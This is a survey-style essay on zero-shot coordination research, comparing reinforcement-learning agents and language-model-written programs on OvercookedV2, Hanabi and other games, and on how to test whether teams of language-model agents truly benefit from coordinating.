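Gessler and colleagues redesigned the game so that cooks would need to exchange information. In the original, both cooks see the whole kitchen and always make the same soup. In OvercookedV2, each cook sees only nearby cells, up to two in each direction in the main experiments. The recipe is random and can change after each delivery. A block in the kitchen displays the current recipe, but only nearby cooks can see it. The cooks' starting positions can also be random.

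In these experiments, a correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, a cook who never learned the recipe could alternate between two possible soups and earn points for about half of them. The penalty reduces the average score from guessing between two equally likely soups to (20 − 20) / 2 = 0.

Cooks can communicate by moving in a particular way or by leaving objects on counters where their partner will see them. These signals mean nothing until the partners agree on a meaning. Some kitchens also have a button that shows the recipe for a limited time but carries a penalty for using it. This button works like the barrier in the Cat-Dog game. In other kitchens, the cooks find out whether a delivery was correct.

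Gessler and colleagues built three types of kitchen from these parts, each with a simpler and a harder layout:

- Grounded Coordination is a longer version of the Cat-Dog game. One cook sees the recipe and the other prepares the food. Partners who know each other can use a free signal, while strangers should pay for the button.
- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button. Cooks have to work out the meaning of each other's signals from whether their deliveries succeed.
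- Demo Cook provides neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe reveals it by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the other has to notice.

### Working out a signal during play

An example with two soups and two signals shows the benefit of forming a protocol during play. Suppose a pair makes ten deliveries, each scoring 20 if correct and −20 if wrong, and the cook who sees the recipe always uses the same signal for the same soup. A partner with a fixed interpretation of the signals will be right every time with half of all strangers and wrong every time with the rest, so it scores 200 or −200 and averages 0. A partner that uses the first result to correct its interpretation averages 0 on the first delivery and can get the other nine right, for an average total of 180.

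*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a repeated version of the Cat-Dog game for the same purpose. In a single round, strangers have no way to agree on what the bulb means, but in later rounds they can build on earlier ones.

Even this requires some common ground. If the cook who gives the signals and the cook who interprets them both switch after a mistake, they will be wrong again. Treutlein and colleagues analyse a similar problem with two levers and two rounds. Players gain 1 point for choosing the same lever and lose 1 for choosing different ones, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works, and other-play doesn't favour one over the other, so its separate runs learned different plans. When a player who repeats is paired with one who switches, they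 choose different levers in the second round and lose a point.

### The scores at release

Gessler and colleagues tested self-play, state augmentation, other-play and fictitious co-play on OvercookedV2, with ten runs of each method and 500 episodes per pairing. Other-play randomly swapped the two soup ingredients in what each agent saw during training. Fictitious co-play trained an agent with a varied group of partners. The group came from eight self-play agents, each saved at three stages of training so that some partners were less skilled.

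The first number in each cell is the self-play score and the second is the cross-play score.

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
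| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

An agent that stood still would score 0 with everyone. It would beat self-play agents in cross-play in four of the six layouts and have no gap between its self-play and cross-play scores. Fictitious co-play had the best cross-play scores in those four layouts and some of the smallest gaps, but it also played badly in self-play.

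*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026, programs written by language models had beaten all four methods in cross-play on every layout.

State augmentation helped most in the simple Demo Cook layout, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. This makes sense because an ingredient in the pot reveals the recipe no matter who put it there, just as any bulb in the Button Game reveals the pet. In the other five layouts, augmented agents scored 60 or less with strangers but at least 137 with their own partners.

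Gessler and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity with more situations is not enough in OvercookedV2. But the comparison with the original game is not quite fair, because agents in the new game have memory, which starts blank in each episode. An agent that starts from a saved state can see the half-finished kitchen around it but doesn't remember how it got that way. State augmentation therefore covers unfamiliar states much better than unfamiliar histories, and histories matter more when agents can't see everything.

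Recordings of the games provide more direct evidence of incompatible conventions. Self-play agents signaled the recipe to each other by, for example, placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, some stopped working and others kept delivering the wrong soup, as one would expect if the agents in each run had invented their own code. These failures are also better evidence that the redesign worked than Tessera and colleagues' audit, whose estimates of private information flow were unreliable.

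Removing arbitrary codes does not by itself give agents a better way to communicate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five cards that differ only in colour and position. Other-play stops agents from always choosing green, but leaves them with no reason to choose any particular card. The paper's method adds a map of where the partner is directing its attention and trains agents to use it. It had the highest cross-play score of the methods tested on the simple Demo Cook layout. But the map is an extra communication channel, so coordinating with a partner that can't provide one would be harder.

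### When separate runs share a convention

High cross-play scores can be misleading if a method always settles on the same arbitrary convention. For example, a programmer could write a Cat-Dog agent that always treats "on" as "cat". Copies of this agent would work perfectly together, so the method would score 10 in both self-play and cross-play, but they would lose 10 points with a partner that treats "on" as "dog".

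Something similar happened in Hanabi, where a hint reveals either the colour or the number of a partner's cards. Other-play agents scored 24.14 out of 25 in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu et al.) reports that separate runs consistently learned to use number hints to tell a partner which card to play. The agents scored much lower with partners trained differently, getting only 4.05 with an agent trained to prefer colour hints and 8.55 with one trained to imitate human players.

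The best version of off-belief learning scored 23.76 in cross-play, only two points more than other-play. It scored 21.78 with the colour-hint agent and 16.76 with the imitation of human players. Cross-play between runs of the same method greatly understated the difference between off-belief learning and other-play.

Treutlein and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of agreement. They trained up to 32 other-play policies in each run, scored them with a randomly generated neural network, and kept the policy with the highest score. Every run used the same network, so separate runs tended to choose compatible policies, and cross-play scores in two toy games came close to the best possible. They consider this contrary to the purpose of the test because the agents succeed through an arbitrary rule that their designers shared. They propose letting designers share general ideas about training,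 but not code, settings or random seeds.

Varying the code, as Wolski and colleagues did, would reveal agreement that depends on such details, but not a preference that comes from the method itself, such as the preference for number hints that other-play produces in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat good cross-play between runs as necessary but not sufficient for cooperating with strangers.

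Partners from outside the training method are a better check, especially if the researcher knows what they will do. *PopGen* (2026) paired Overcooked agents with cooks that did only part of the job. With a partner that filled the pots and started them cooking but never served, self-play agents served 5.55 soups per episode, and agents trained with the paper's method served 8.14. Another partner fetched dishes and served soup but never fetched onions. The paper's agents switched jobs and put 5.18 onions in the pot per episode, compared with 0.23 before. The self-play agents also stopped fetching dishes, so the change of partner clearly affected them, but they put in no onions.

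## Do language models cooperate with strangers or recall the benchmark?

Agents trained by reinforcement learning start with no knowledge of a game, so they can memorise only what happens during their own training. A language model's training text, by contrast, may include the paper that introduced a benchmark, descriptions of strategies that work, or a website where experienced players explain their conventions. The model could then earn a high score by recalling a solution instead of working one out.

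Recall is a particular problem for cross-play. Two programs may share a convention because their models were trained on text describing it, and researchers could then mistake this overlap in training data for an ability to cooperate with strangers.

### Programs written for unknown partners

Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs that play the game. Each run combines a model with a coding harness, software that lets the model edit files and run code. The model receives a description of the game, a template for the program and a tool for running test games. It has no internet access and cannot read the simulator's source code. It has two hours to write, test and revise the program, which then plays without the model's help.

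The model is told to write a program that will score well with programs from other runs, and is warned against private conventions. But it can only test its program with copies of that same program, so a high test score may come from the private conventions it was warned against.

Each run starts in a fresh workspace with a differently worded prompt. For each model and game, the researchers made six runs and had every pairing play 1,024 games. Playing that many games makes each pairing's score precise, but six runs is a small sample. Wolski and colleagues observed that cross-play scores tend to form separate clusters, so a study needs enough runs to find them all. If a model chose an incompatible strategy in 10% of its runs, six runs would miss it 53% of the time.

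### Scores on OvercookedV2 and Yokai

In OvercookedV2, some cooks can't see the recipe and have to learn it from their partners. Wolski and colleagues used Yokai, a card game in which players try to gather the cards of each colour into a connected group. On each turn, a player looks at two face-down cards, moves one and gives a hint.

The table compares the best cross-play score of any earlier method with the scores of programs written by two of the strongest models. Each program's self-play score comes first, followed by its cross-play score.

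| Game | Best earlier cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
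| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 8.2 / 8.0 | 8.4 / 8.0 |

In the Grounded Coordination and Demo Cook kitchens, Astra's programs scored at most 7 points lower with partners from other runs (cross-play) than in self-play. In the wide Test-Time Protocol kitchen, they scored 37 points lower, and programs by Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 to 120. Incompatible signals are the likely cause. Weaker models did much worse in that kitchen, where GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored 67 in self-play and 4 in cross-play.

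The last two Yokai rows are less informative about cooperation with strangers, because the earlier methods had not learned to play those versions and scored almost nothing even in self-play. Both models' programs also beat the human average of 5.7 in the nine-card game with imperfect memory, but a program can store every card it has seen, so this advantage may have little to do with cooperation.

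### Hanabi: perfect agreement among relatives

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also tested each method with outside partners. One group of bots had learned from over 147,000 games played by people. Another bot, Will-Hanabi, follows the first level of the H-group conventions, a published set of rules that human players use to interpret hints. Under these rules, a player who has to discard normally gives up the oldest card they have received no hint about. A hint about that card can therefore be a warning to keep it.

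The researchers ran some of the coding agents with a copy of these rules and others without. The highest possible score is 25.

| Method | Self-play | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO with a large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no rules supplied | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
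| GPT-6 Astra, rules supplied | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no rules supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The agents with a large entropy bonus cooperate almost perfectly with partners from other runs but fail with the bot Will-Hanabi, much as other-play agents failed with a partner that preferred colour hints. Fable's programs scored lower with partners from other runs, but even without the rules they scored over three times as much with Will-Hanabi as the entropy-bonus agents did.

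The scoring rule exaggerates the failure because a team that loses all its lives scores zero, however many cards it has already played. If every game that avoided this scored 20 points, an average of 4.41 would mean that 78% of games ended in zero. The agents may therefore play reasonably well with the bot until they misread a few hints and lose all their lives.

Testing with one outside partner is also not enough to tell whether a system cooperates with strangers or recalls the benchmark. Off-belief learning scored about the same as Fable's programs with the bots trained on human games, but only about a third as much as those programs with Will-Hanabi.

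Chirra and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They trained a neural network in self-play and added a penalty that grows as the network strays from a coding agent's program. The penalty is −0.2 log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the action the program would choose. With a program that Astra had written from the H-group rules, the agents scored 24.14 across runs and 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, which scores 21.05 with itself. This tests whether agents can follow conventions that partners have agreed on in advance, which is easier than cooperating with a complete stranger.

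### What the models could recall

Chirra and colleagues tested the models' prior knowledge by asking them about OvercookedV2 and the H-group conventions. They repeated the questions three times and used another language model to grade the answers.

| Model | Kitchens named, out of 6 | Kitchen strategies | Drawing the kitchens | Hanabi conventions | Applying them to examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
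| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 6% | 14% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0% | 0% | 85% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 35% | 38% | 86% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 56% | 37% | 89% | 75% |

No model reconstructed a kitchen exactly. (The percentages for drawing give credit for partly correct answers.)

Astra's failure to name a kitchen is weak evidence that it knew nothing about the kitchens, because a model may recognise something in a detailed description that it cannot recall when asked a bare question. Recalling the layouts would have helped little anyway, since the models received a description of the game's configuration. Recalling strategies would have helped more, but Astra scored zero on those.

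Comparing Astra with Fable gives more convincing evidence against recall as the main cause of the high scores. Fable could recall far more about the benchmark, yet each model had the higher cross-play score in three of the six kitchens. If recall were the main cause, Fable should have had a clear lead.

Recall is harder to rule out in Hanabi. Without any rules in its workspace, Fable wrote programs that scored 14.87 with Will-Hanabi, possibly in part by remembering how people play. GPT-5.6 Sol remembered almost as many of the conventions, but its programs scored only 7.42. Sol was also the worst at applying the conventions to examples, so the models may have differed mainly in how well they used what they knew.

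In the three-player game, players can make a move called a finesse, in which one player hints at a card that cannot be played yet, and the next player infers that they hold the missing card and plays it. Without the rules, Astra's programs gave the necessary hint in 0.35% of the situations that allowed it and never completed the move. With the rules, they gave the hint 43% of the time and completed the move 32% of the time. Astra may have remembered the finesse, but its programs made little use of it until the model was given the rules.

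A cleaner test would use a bot that follows conventions the researchers invented for the test. A model that had not been shown these conventions could not score well by remembering them.

### Two new kitchens

Chirra and colleagues also designed two kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, so no model could have read how to solve them. Again, the first number is the self-play score and the second is the cross-play score.

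| Method | Block Grid | Pipeline Cook |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO in self-play | 90 / 31 | 80 / 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 / 45 | 64 / 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 / 69 | 77 / 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 / 66 | 81 / 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 / 64 | 80 / 75 |

With partners from other runs, Astra's programs kept 89% of their self-play score in Block Grid and 95% in Pipeline Cook, while the IPPO agents kept 34% and 45%. The IPPO agents scored higher with their own partners in Block Grid, so the programs' advantage there came from working with unfamiliar partners rather than from cooking faster.

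These results rule out memorised solutions to the particular kitchens, but the models could still be recalling general advice about Overcooked, since the new kitchens have the same kinds of equipment and basic jobs. The comparison also includes only one earlier method, ordinary self-play.

### Shared reading as a common cause

Even in a new kitchen, two programs might coordinate because the models behind them learned the same habits from the same text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* describes a small card game in which a pair could take a safe 8 points or earn 10 by agreeing which of two signals, A or C, stood for which card. Neither code was better, yet programs written by five different models averaged 9.53 points when paired across models, because nearly all of them used A for card 1 and C for card 2.

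The same kind of reasoning failed in the Cat-Dog game, where Alice can use a light to signal which pet she sees. Some programs treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so that "off" meant cat, while others made "on" mean cat. Gemini 3 Pro's programs earned the full 10 points with one another but averaged −1.63 with other models' programs. Alphabetical order also depends on the language of the instructions, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

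*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) also found that models share some habits but not all. One model sent another a signal about a target word, using 30 word pairs that each model could solve with a copy of itself. When the sender and receiver were different models, they succeeded between 40% and 83% of the time, depending on the combination. Most combinations did better than chance, though with so few word pairs the weaker results could be luck.

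Such habits probably explain little of the coding study's results in Grounded Coordination and Demo Cook, where partners don't need an arbitrary code, but they could matter more in Test-Time Protocol. One of Fable's programs signals the first recipe by standing on the left and the second by standing on the right, a code another model might well guess.

Programs written by different models also worked together, and Astra's programs paired with Fable's did best. Different companies developed the two models, but both were probably trained on much of the same public text. A quirk of one model therefore can't explain their cooperation, but text they both learned from still could.

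Another experiment gives a better reason to doubt that shared training text is enough. Chirra and colleagues asked the same models to maximise their self-play score instead. The stronger models then wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Their training text had not changed, so sharing it did not automatically make their programs compatible. However, a model writing a program to play with strangers may choose the convention it predicts they will choose, and shared training text would make those predictions agree.

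People rely on common knowledge too, as Chirra and colleagues point out. Two strangers who both assume that "left" goes with "first" are still cooperating. But cooperation that relies on shared assumptions may fail with partners from a different background, so the results are stronger evidence that current language models can cooperate with each other than that they can cooperate with any stranger.

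### What the code can settle

Unlike a neural network, a program can be read line by line. If nothing in the code depends on what the partner does or changes, the program cannot respond to its partner. Many of the published examples do contain such dependence:

- One of Astra's programs for Test-Time Protocol places a marker and records which ingredient the cook then adds. It reuses signals that worked and tries another if the cook does nothing.
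- One of Fable's programs changes its code if the pot stays empty for 20 steps, or if the cook starts the wrong soup after the signal has been in place for 10. It can switch up to four times in a game.
- Another of Fable's programs considers 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates their probabilities after deliveries. The program for the other cook always signals in the same way, so in this pair only one side adapts to the meaning of the signals.

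The source code does not show how often these branches run in actual games, or how many points they add. If two programs start with the same left-right code, neither needs to correct the other. Their high score would come from that shared convention, even though both contain elaborate instructions for handling misunderstandings. Researchers could measure each branch's use and effect by counting how often it runs, then replaying the games with it switched off.

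To test whether the programs can handle a different convention, an experimenter has to change how their partners behave, for example by reversing the meaning of a partner's signals halfway through a game. A program that adapts should make a few wrong soups and then recover, while one that relies on the original meanings would keep making the wrong soup.

Fable ran a small version of this test on its own initiative. While working on the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen, it wrote several alternative partners and found that some could not read its signals. It then added the ability to switch codes. According to its notes, one partner, which signalled by the number of markers, was still incompatible at the end. Fable wrote these partners itself, so they may share assumptions with it that an outsider's partners would not.

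In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) used altered partners in a different game, with models that chose each move themselves. In The Mind, two players must play their numbered cards in ascending order without communicating, so the only clue to a partner's hand is how long the partner waits. The researchers wrote partners with known strategies. One waits half a second for each number between the last card played and its own lowest card, so after a 20 it waits 10 seconds to play a 40. Another starts at the same speed but adjusts to the other player, giving 30% of the weight to the latest play. If that player takes one second per number, the partner's estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 seconds per number.

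The strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, were at least as successful as the 150 human players, but the people adapted more to their partners during the game. A model can therefore score well with unfamiliar partners by using a sensible general strategy and adjusting little to each partner.

### Why earlier models failed

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* had reached a much more negative conclusion. The models' programs for the Cat-Dog game averaged 9.75 in self-play, 2.41 when paired with programs from other runs of the same model, and −0.51 with programs from other models. Showing Bob the pet would have guaranteed a score of 5. When Gemini 3 Pro played the game directly, it noted that any meaning assigned to the light would be arbitrary, but chose one anyway to avoid the penalty for showing the pet.

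That study used older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each program was a single attempt with no test games. Chirra and colleagues also had three newer models write programs in one attempt, to separate the effects of these two differences. Astra's single attempts scored higher in cross-play than the strongest reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten games, so better models account for much of the change.

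Feedback from test games helped too. Revised programs beat single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons. In the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen, for example, the cross-play score of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rose from 69 to 155. The harness alone made little difference, since the first versions written with it, before any feedback, beat single attempts in only eight comparisons.

The instructions may also have mattered. Both studies told the models to prepare for unfamiliar partners, but only the newer study's standard prompt warned against private conventions. When the earlier study added a similar warning, its Cat-Dog programs' scores rose from 2.41 to 4.55 when paired with programs from other runs, and from −0.51 to 4.46 when paired with programs from other models. The warning helped much less in most of that study's other games.

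The games also differ in that a cook in OvercookedV2 can watch its partner and correct mistakes over many deliveries, while Bob gets only one guess. Newer models still have trouble with the Cat-Dog game when they play it directly. As Alice, GPT-5.6 Sol showed Bob the pet in only 11% of trials even at high reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%. Both models wrote programs that cooperated well in most of the OvercookedV2 kitchens. Running the coding agents on the Cat-Dog game would show whether they have learned to avoid arbitrary codes or do well mainly when they have time to recover from them.

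## Do benchmarks for teams of language models need a team?

Several copies of a language model can divide a job, exchange messages and choose their actions as they go. When such a team beats a single agent, that agent might have done as well with the team's resources, and any system's score can vary from run to run. Yet researchers often describe such a win as the whole being greater than the sum of its parts, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) observes.

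Adding agents also adds computation. Suppose one agent solves half of all tasks and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer. If attempts are independent, two agents that never communicate will produce at least one correct answer on 75% of tasks. Four agents will do so on 94%, as would a single agent given four attempts.

Most benchmarks can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 hand-picked works, including 18 benchmarks, and found that most of the benchmarks record only task success. Many were designed for single agents, so this matters mainly when researchers use them to compare teams. Zhang recommends also reporting the speed-up over one agent, the quality of collaboration and the overhead of coordinating. A speed-up alone would not show coordination, since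 three clerks sorting separate piles finish sooner than one without responding to each other.

### Controls for a team's score

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the team's whole budget | Model, task and total computing | Dividing the work helped or hurt |
| The team without messages | Number of agents and their budget | Messages affected the result |
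| The team with messages shuffled between tasks | Amount and style of messages | The content of the messages mattered |
| The team with delayed messages | Content of messages | Their timing mattered |
| The same system again on the same tasks | Everything the experimenter can control | How large a gap chance can produce |

A fair budget includes the text that agents read and write as messages, and the single agent must be free to use its share for checking or retrying. Writing a message may also help the sender think, so the best no-message control lets agents write messages but doesn't deliver them. Shuffled messages can mislead the team, so they may lower its score even if the real messages were useless. It therefore helps to test both undelivered and shuffled messages. Even without messages, agents may respond to one another through the task.

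### Large gaps between equivalent systems

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured how much scores vary by chance on 100 retail tasks from τ²-bench. In each task, an assistant uses a shop's software to help a simulated customer, and a program then checks the shop's records. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the assistant and the customer.

The assistant attempted each task twice. If the first attempt failed, its last three software commands went into a shared store. The researchers compared three arrangements:

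- With the "pull" channel, the assistant's instructions for the second attempt included a summary of the stored commands.
- With the "intercept" channel, the assistant received a warning whenever it repeated a stored command exactly.
- In the baseline without coordination, the assistant never saw the store.

The notes thus came from an earlier attempt at the same task, and no live teammate took part.

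On the second attempt, all three arrangements succeeded 54% of the time. On the first attempt, when the store was empty and neither channel could help, success rates were 62% with pull, 54% in the baseline and 44% with intercept. The 18-point gap between pull and intercept was statistically significant even after correction for three comparisons. When the researchers repeated the experiment, intercept did better than pull by 3 points.

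The cleanest comparison is between intercept and the baseline, because the program handled their requests identically while the store was empty. The baseline led by 10 points in the first run and tied in the second. Combining the runs gives it a lead of 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +12. The researchers had chosen the least random setting for the model, but its answers still varied, and one differently worded reply from the customer could change the rest of the conversation.

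To see whether the notes helped, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared the arrangements two at a time, using second attempts at tasks that both had failed the first time. Each comparison covered 28 to 35 tasks, and on most of them the two arrangements again had the same result. Only the tasks where one succeeded and the other failed show which did better. There were 10 such tasks for pull against intercept, 8 for pull against the baseline, and 17 for intercept against the baseline.

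These numbers are too small to detect even a large benefit reliably. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each pair were a coin toss. With 8 pairs, only 8–0 is significant at the usual 5% level, because a split of 7–1 or more uneven would occur by chance 7% of the time. If a channel truly won three-quarters of such pairs, it would win all eight only 10% of the time (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). At that win rate, the chance of a significant result would be 24% with 10 pairs and 57% with 17. The baseline did slightly better than both channels, winning 6–2 against pull and 11–6 against intercept, which is equally weak evidence that the notes did harm.

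### A six-point gain that could be chance

Suppose a developer gives a team a shared notebook and its score on 100 tasks rises from 54% to 60%. The two versions have the same result on 68 tasks. Of the other 32, the version with the notebook wins on 19 and the original wins on 13. The first run of the comparison between intercept and the baseline also had 32 differing results.

If the notebook made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 19–13 would occur about 38% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain is roughly −5 to +17 points. With 32 differing results, the gain would be significant only if the split were at least 23–9 in the notebook's favor, a gain of 14 points.

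Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that a paired experiment with this much variation needs 249 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain and 1,003 for a 5-point gain, but the retail benchmark has 114.

They also list ten published gains from coordination methods, seven of which are below 12 points, the upper end of their interval. They don't conclude that those gains are false, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. Chance differences also shrink as the number of tasks grows, so a 6-point gain over thousands of tasks could be real. In smaller trials of 30 tasks, gaps on first attempts were about zero for airline customer service but reached 20 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the retail tasks.

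### Tasks that no agent can solve alone

A benchmark can force agents to communicate by dividing the necessary information among them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) does this with HiddenBench, which adapts a method psychologists use to study group decisions. In one task, four agents choose whether to evacuate people to a hill, a town or a city. All four know seven facts that make the hill look like a poor choice, such as a mudslide on its walking trails. Each also knows one fact that the others don't. Together, these four facts suggest that the bridge to the city will flood and the tunnel to the town is blocked. The agents aren't told that their information differs.

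On HiddenBench, across 65 tasks and 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The single agent answered without any discussion, so extra computing can't explain its lead. Agents in the teams also choose once before they talk, which provides a comparison without messages. Those first choices were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

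The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers selected tasks. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed when the facts were divided among them. Another experiment shows more directly that the agents could use the facts once they had them but had failed to bring them up. On 18 tasks, the researchers made every agent share everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%.

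Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, reach a different diagnosis. They divide randomly generated data among 2 to 100 agents, who must all report the same correct answer to a problem such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. The researchers also gave one agent all the data and calculated

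relative coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate).

If a single agent succeeds 80% of the time and a team succeeds 40% of the time, the relative loss in success rate is 0.5. For GPT-OSS-120B, this loss was already 0.15 to 0.49 with two agents, and it reached 0.8 to 1 with 50 agents on the two harder groups of tasks.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. They point to a gap between partial and full success. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for close-enough answers and 62% for exact ones. But an agent missing one colleague's data could also get close to the right total, so this gap doesn't show that the agents had all the information they needed. HiddenBench's forced disclosure is a better test because it changes what agents share. Both diagnoses could still be right, since using a handful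 of facts to choose among a few options is easier than sorting a long list. Forcing disclosure in Silo-Bench would help settle the question.

These benchmarks need a team only because their designers divided the information. The results suggest giving all the facts to one agent when possible. A team becomes useful when privacy rules or the amount of data prevents this.

### ALEM: new coordination tasks in every game

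The survival game ALEM makes some actions require several agents, rather than hiding facts. Three agents explore, gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters. In each game, the program randomly selects which trees, ores, building sites and enemies involve coordination. Some need two or three agents to act on the same turn, while others let one agent start a job that another must finish within a time limit. Some tasks are impossible for one agent, and others only give a bonus for joint action. Because these requirements change each game, agents can't rely on a memorized list of which objects need help.

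Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team of three copies. In the hardest of three settings, agents have 3 to 6 steps to complete a handover, and an agent that attempts another's specialised job succeeds 10% of the time. The table shows scores in this setting as percentages of the maximum reward.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
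| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Best reinforcement-learning team, a billion training steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as Gemini on ordinary tasks but earned less than a quarter as much from coordination. A single total would have hidden much of this difference.

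In ALEM's no-message control, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Gemma's coordination score fell from 8.8 to 3.8, and its ordinary score rose slightly. This is good evidence that messages helped the agents act together, because if removing them had only confused the agents, ordinary scores should have fallen about as much. Gemini's agents tried to coordinate timing in 36% of their messages, and Gemma's in 22%. Delaying messages would show how much of the benefit depends on timing.

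The solo control is more limited. Tessera and colleagues ran it with Gemma only and compared only rewards from ordinary tasks, because one agent can't complete tasks that require several. A single agent earned 12.8% of the maximum. Three agents earned 11.4% in a version without special roles or coordination tasks, and 7.3% in the full game on the hardest setting. The difference between 12.8% and 11.4% is within the margin of error, so the team gained no clear advantage from making about three times as many decisions. The drop to 7.3% is harder to interpret, since the full game also makes some materials impossible to collect alone.

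### CoCoBench: four kinds of coordination

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, divide coordination into four types and score each separately. Their 897 tasks place two to four robots in a simulated home:

- In task allocation, robots divide independent chores. The score is the time a reference plan needs divided by the time the team took, up to a maximum of 1.
- In sequential ordering, robots must do things in the right order, such as filling a cabinet before closing it. The score falls with the share of relevant actions that break the order, and any rule violation halves it.
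- In mutual exclusion, robots share a single knife. The score falls when they try to use it at the same time or take longer than the reference plan.
- In handoff coordination, one robot leaves objects at a transfer point for another to collect. The score falls when objects pile up or the second robot has to wait.

The table shows results for four of the 11 models tested. The first number is the percentage of tasks completed, and the second is the coordination score.

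| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 57.3 / 0.63 | 38.1 / 0.50 | 71.6 / 0.64 | 95.0 / 0.91 |
| Ordering | 90.2 / 0.96 | 94.7 / 1.00 | 3.6 / 0.44 | 4.9 / 0.45 |
| Exclusion | 96.5 / 1.00 | 93.9 / 0.99 | 93.5 / 0.99 | 1.3 / 0.73 |
| Handoff | 94.2 / 0.99 | 85.7 / 0.99 | 61.6 / 0.77 | 0.0 / 0.18 |
| All tasks | 84.8 / 0.90 | 78.5 / 0.87 | 57.6 / 0.71 | 24.6 / 0.57 |

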